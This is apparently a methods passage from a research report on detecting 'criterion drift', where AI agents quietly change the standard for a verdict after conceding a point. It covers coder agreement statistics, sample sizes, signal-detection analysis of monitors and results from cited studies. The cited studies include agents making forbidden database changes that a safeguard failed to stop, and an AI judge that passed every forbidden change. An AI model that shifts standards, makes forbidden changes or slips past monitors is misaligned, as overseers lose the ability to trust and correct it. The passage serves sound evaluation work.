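A pair of human coders will usually judge whether a standard has drifted, and they may find it hard to tell a changed standard from a new argument about the facts. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Inter-Agent Influence*. In their experiments, one agent sought another's approval for a proposal, and annotators had to say whether the first agent had changed the proposal or only described it differently. Annotators were instructed to check who owned a commitment and whether the original proposal already contained it. An agent was reframing existing facts if it argued that work already in the document met the requirement, and changing the proposal if it offered to do new work first. An offer made after the agent had accepted a rejection didn't count.

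These rules also apply to debates if coders ask whether the standard was in the original rule and whether the agent's verdict depends on it.

| What A writes after accepting 180 ms | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "That leaves only 20 ms to spare, but I'd adopt it" | Reframed fact | The quantity, limit and verdict all fit the rule |
| "That leaves only 20 ms to spare, so I'd reject it" | Changed criterion | A now requires a lower median |
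| "The slowest 1% take 900 ms, so I'd reject it" | Changed criterion | A quantity outside the rule decides the verdict |
| "I'd adopt it, and next time we should measure slow requests too" | No change | A has already given the verdict that the rule supports |

Even with detailed rules, Smith and colleagues' annotators did badly on this question. Two people who read the same transcript gave the same answer 72% of the time, which sounds respectable until one allows for chance. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which *Trace2Eval* (2026), on evaluating coding agents, gives as

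κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected from how often each coder uses each answer. Kappa was 0.09. Working backwards, pₑ must have been about 69%, so the annotators barely did better than two people answering at random in the same proportions. (Only 39 pairs of answers went into this figure, so it is imprecise.)

The automatic scorer and the annotators disagreed partly because they considered different periods. The scorer counted an offer to change the proposal at any point in the conversation, while annotators tended to stop counting the offer once the other agent had rejected it. A rubric for drift should therefore state the period it covers, such as from the concession to the agent's final verdict.

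If drift is rare, kappa can also be low even when coders agree on nearly every turn. Suppose two coders read 100 turns. They both find drift in 3 and both find none in 85, and each finds drift in 6 where the other finds none. They agree on 88% of turns, but kappa is only 0.27. Another statistic, Gwet's AC1, uses the same formula as kappa but sets pₑ = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of turns that the coders call drift. Here π is 0.09 and AC1 is 0.86. Because the two statistics can differ this much on the same codings, an experimenter should publish both, with the raw counts. The counts are the most informative here, because they show that the coders agreed on just 3 of the 15 turns that either of them called drift.

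Im's study is a useful model for the rest of the procedure. Two people independently labelled 120 conversations without knowing which model or safeguard each involved or how any automatic method had scored it. They agreed well on whether the agent had handled the task correctly (84.2%, κ = 0.69), but on whether it had followed the policy they agreed in only 65.0% of conversations. As planned, they met once to clarify the policy criterion and then applied it again separately. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but κ was still only 0.31 because both had begun to answer "compliant" more often. They settled the remaining disagreements in a meeting, wrote down their reasons and kept the original labels. Im was one of the two coders, which is a weakness of the study.

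Blinding coders is harder in a drift experiment because the transcripts contain the pins and flags. Coders could instead use the concession and the private answers collected after each round, which give A's rule and verdict without showing the safeguard. A might still mention a flag in those answers, so the experimenter should remove such remarks and ask coders afterwards to guess which arm each debate came from.

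The coders should report separately on whether the criterion changed and which part changed. In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators decided whether an agent should act, ask, request permission or refuse in each of 156 scenarios. Pairs of annotators agreed on 63% to 69% of the four-way choices, but on 74% to 80% when the only question was whether the agent should act. Two coders may likewise agree that the criterion changed but disagree about whether the change was a new threshold or a heavier burden of proof.

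If a model codes most of the transcripts, the study should report the model's agreement with people separately from the people's agreement with each other, as in *Trace2Eval*. The model's agreement with itself isn't enough, because Im's judge agreed with itself almost perfectly but passed every forbidden change.

### How many concessions the test needs

Suppose agents drift after 30% of concessions without a safeguard, and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15% at the 5% significance level. The number of independent concessions needed in each arm is approximately

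n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.30 and p₂ is 0.15. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. This gives 7.84 × 0.3375 / 0.0225, or about 118, and a slightly more careful formula gives 121. So the experiment needs about 120 concessions per arm, or 480 across the four arms.

The study will need more than 120 debates to get 120 concessions if agents often refuse to concede. If A accepts the correction in 60% of debates, it will need 200. Comparing each of the three safeguards with no safeguard also takes three tests, and any of them could produce a false positive by chance. Dividing the 5% significance level by three to allow for this raises the requirement to about 157 concessions per arm.

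Concessions from the same debate provide less information than independent ones, because an agent that drifts once may well drift again. With m concessions per debate and a correlation of ρ between them, the experimenter multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For three concessions per debate and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, so each arm needs 192 concessions from 64 debates instead of 120 independent concessions. Repeated runs of one question are also correlated. Im ran 90 tasks 24 times each and calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of treating the 2,160 conversations as independent. A drift experiment should therefore use many different questions, since 120 runs of the library debate would measure drift on only one.

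The 30% drift rate is an assumption. If agents drift after only 10% of concessions, detecting a fall to 5% takes about 430 concessions per arm, so a small pilot should estimate the rate first. Estimates of the share of drift that agents announce will be uncertain in any case. An arm with 120 concessions and 15% drift has only 18 cases of drift, and if agents announce half of them, the 95% interval runs from roughly 27% to 73%.

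### Telling a better safeguard from a stricter one

A monitor that raises fewer false flags may have become better at recognising drift, or it may have become more reluctant to flag anything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities using the monitor's hit rate H (the share of drifting turns that it flags) and its false-alarm rate FA (the share of other turns that it flags):

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

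c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. A higher d′ means the monitor distinguishes the two kinds of turn better, and a higher c means it needs more evidence to raise a flag. The theory's name for c is "criterion", but this report calls it "strictness" to avoid confusion with the rule under debate.

Suppose an operator rewrites a monitor's prompt and its false alarms fall from 20% to 8%, while its hits fall from 80% to 60%.

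| Prompt | Hits | False alarms | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80% | 20% | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.68 | 0 |
| New | 60% | 8% | 0.25 | −1.41 | 1.66 | 0.58 |

The new prompt mainly makes the monitor stricter and hardly changes its ability to tell drifting turns from others. It could still be worth using. If 10% of turns drift, the new prompt raises the share of flags that are correct from 31% to 45%, but the monitor misses twice as many drifting turns.

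The same calculation shows why the experiment needs justified amendments. Here a hit means blocking an unjustified change of criterion, and a false alarm means blocking a justified one. Suppose the judge blocks 60% of unjustified changes without a pin and 80% with one, so the share that gets through halves from 40% to 20%. If the pin also raises the share of justified amendments blocked from 8% to 20%, these are the same two rows in reverse order. d′ barely changes, and the pin has only made the judge more likely to block any change. If the judge instead blocked 80% of unjustified changes and still only 8% of justified ones, d′ would rise to 2.25.

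An experimenter needs a fair number of both kinds of case to detect such a difference. With 60 of each, the 95% interval around a d′ of 1.68 extends about 0.5 either way. The formulas also assume that the evidence for both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width. They fail if the judge blocks all or none of the cases of one kind, because z is then infinite.

In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to language models' decisions about when to act. On a test of when to call a software tool, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. The two models therefore needed opposite corrections, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

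Dong and colleagues then built a test in which a program computes every answer. One set of questions asks whether to use a humidifier or an industrial dehumidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Both rooms require the same knowledge of the machines, but the right answer flips. The paired versions of the library question above follow the same idea. Of the 21 models whose strictness the researchers could measure well with reasoning switched off, 18 said "yes" less often than the facts warranted. Size didn't determine strictness, and of two releases of one 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one was stricter than neutral and the other more lenient.

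The researchers also changed strictness on purpose by adjusting a model's internal activity to make it readier to act, then training the original model to imitate the adjusted copy. In four models this shifted strictness without a significant change in d′ or its equivalent. Accuracy improved in models that had been too cautious and got worse in those that had been too ready to act.

A drift monitor could have the same biases, although none of these models was checking for drift. Some models tended to answer "no" whatever the question. The researchers discovered this by also asking whether using the tool was a mistake, so that "no" meant "go ahead". A monitor should similarly answer both "Has the criterion changed?" and "Is the criterion still the same?" on a sample of turns. An operator who switches to a new release of the model should measure its strictness again before relying on the old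 flag rates.

### What similar safeguards have achieved

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* tests a safeguard that seems mainly to have made agents stricter about adopting a peer's answer, without making them better at judging when to do so. The experimenters picked the fifth of cases where an agent looked most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the agent to think independently. Switches from a right answer to a wrong one fell by 1.4 percentage points, but switches from wrong to right fell by 2.1. Accuracy changed by −0.8 points (interval −3.5 to 2.0), so there was no detectable benefit.

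Tian, Yin and colleagues (2026) had more success in *ForeSci* with checks placed between the evidence and the decision. Their agents read research papers published before a cutoff date and made decisions such as which problem a team should work on next. The agents often cited relevant evidence but made the wrong decision. One agent ranked a research topic last because its tools were immature, while the reference answer ranked it first for the same reason. The agent's answer scored 0.89 out of 1 for how well the evidence supported it and 0.20 for how well it matched what the field went on to do.

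Tian and colleagues call this evidence-to-decision drift and score four forms of it from 0 to 3:

- Scope drift, where the decision is too broad or too narrow.
- Causal-role drift, which confuses a cause with a symptom or an opportunity.
- Intervention-mode drift, where the agent recommends the wrong kind of action.
- Temporal-horizon drift, which aims at the wrong stage of a field's development.

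The check depended on the task. For instance, an agent looking for the main obstacle in a field first had to separate the observed failures from their immediate and underlying causes. With the checks, the average drift score fell by 0.16 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.20). The score for matching later developments rose by 0.028, and a score for factual accuracy rose by 0.051. Most of the gain came from answers that had drifted badly to begin with, while answers with little drift hardly changed.

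This is encouraging but indirect evidence for flags that appear only when the pinned rule no longer supports a verdict. Tian and colleagues measured how far a decision departed from a reference answer, and no agent in their study had conceded a point or defended an earlier verdict.

Im's safeguards did less well. They checked an agent's proposed database change before it was made, and the fullest version could ask for a correction or stop the conversation. Without them, 11.1% of conversations contained a forbidden change, and adding them did not significantly reduce that rate. Im traced individual cases and found that the checker rejected valid requests because it worked from a summary that left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. A drift monitor that reads a summary of the debate could fail in the same way if the summary omits the accepted figure or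 the pin's definition of response time. Before running 480 concessions, the experimenter should read the monitor's input from a few debates and check that a person could reach the right answer from it.
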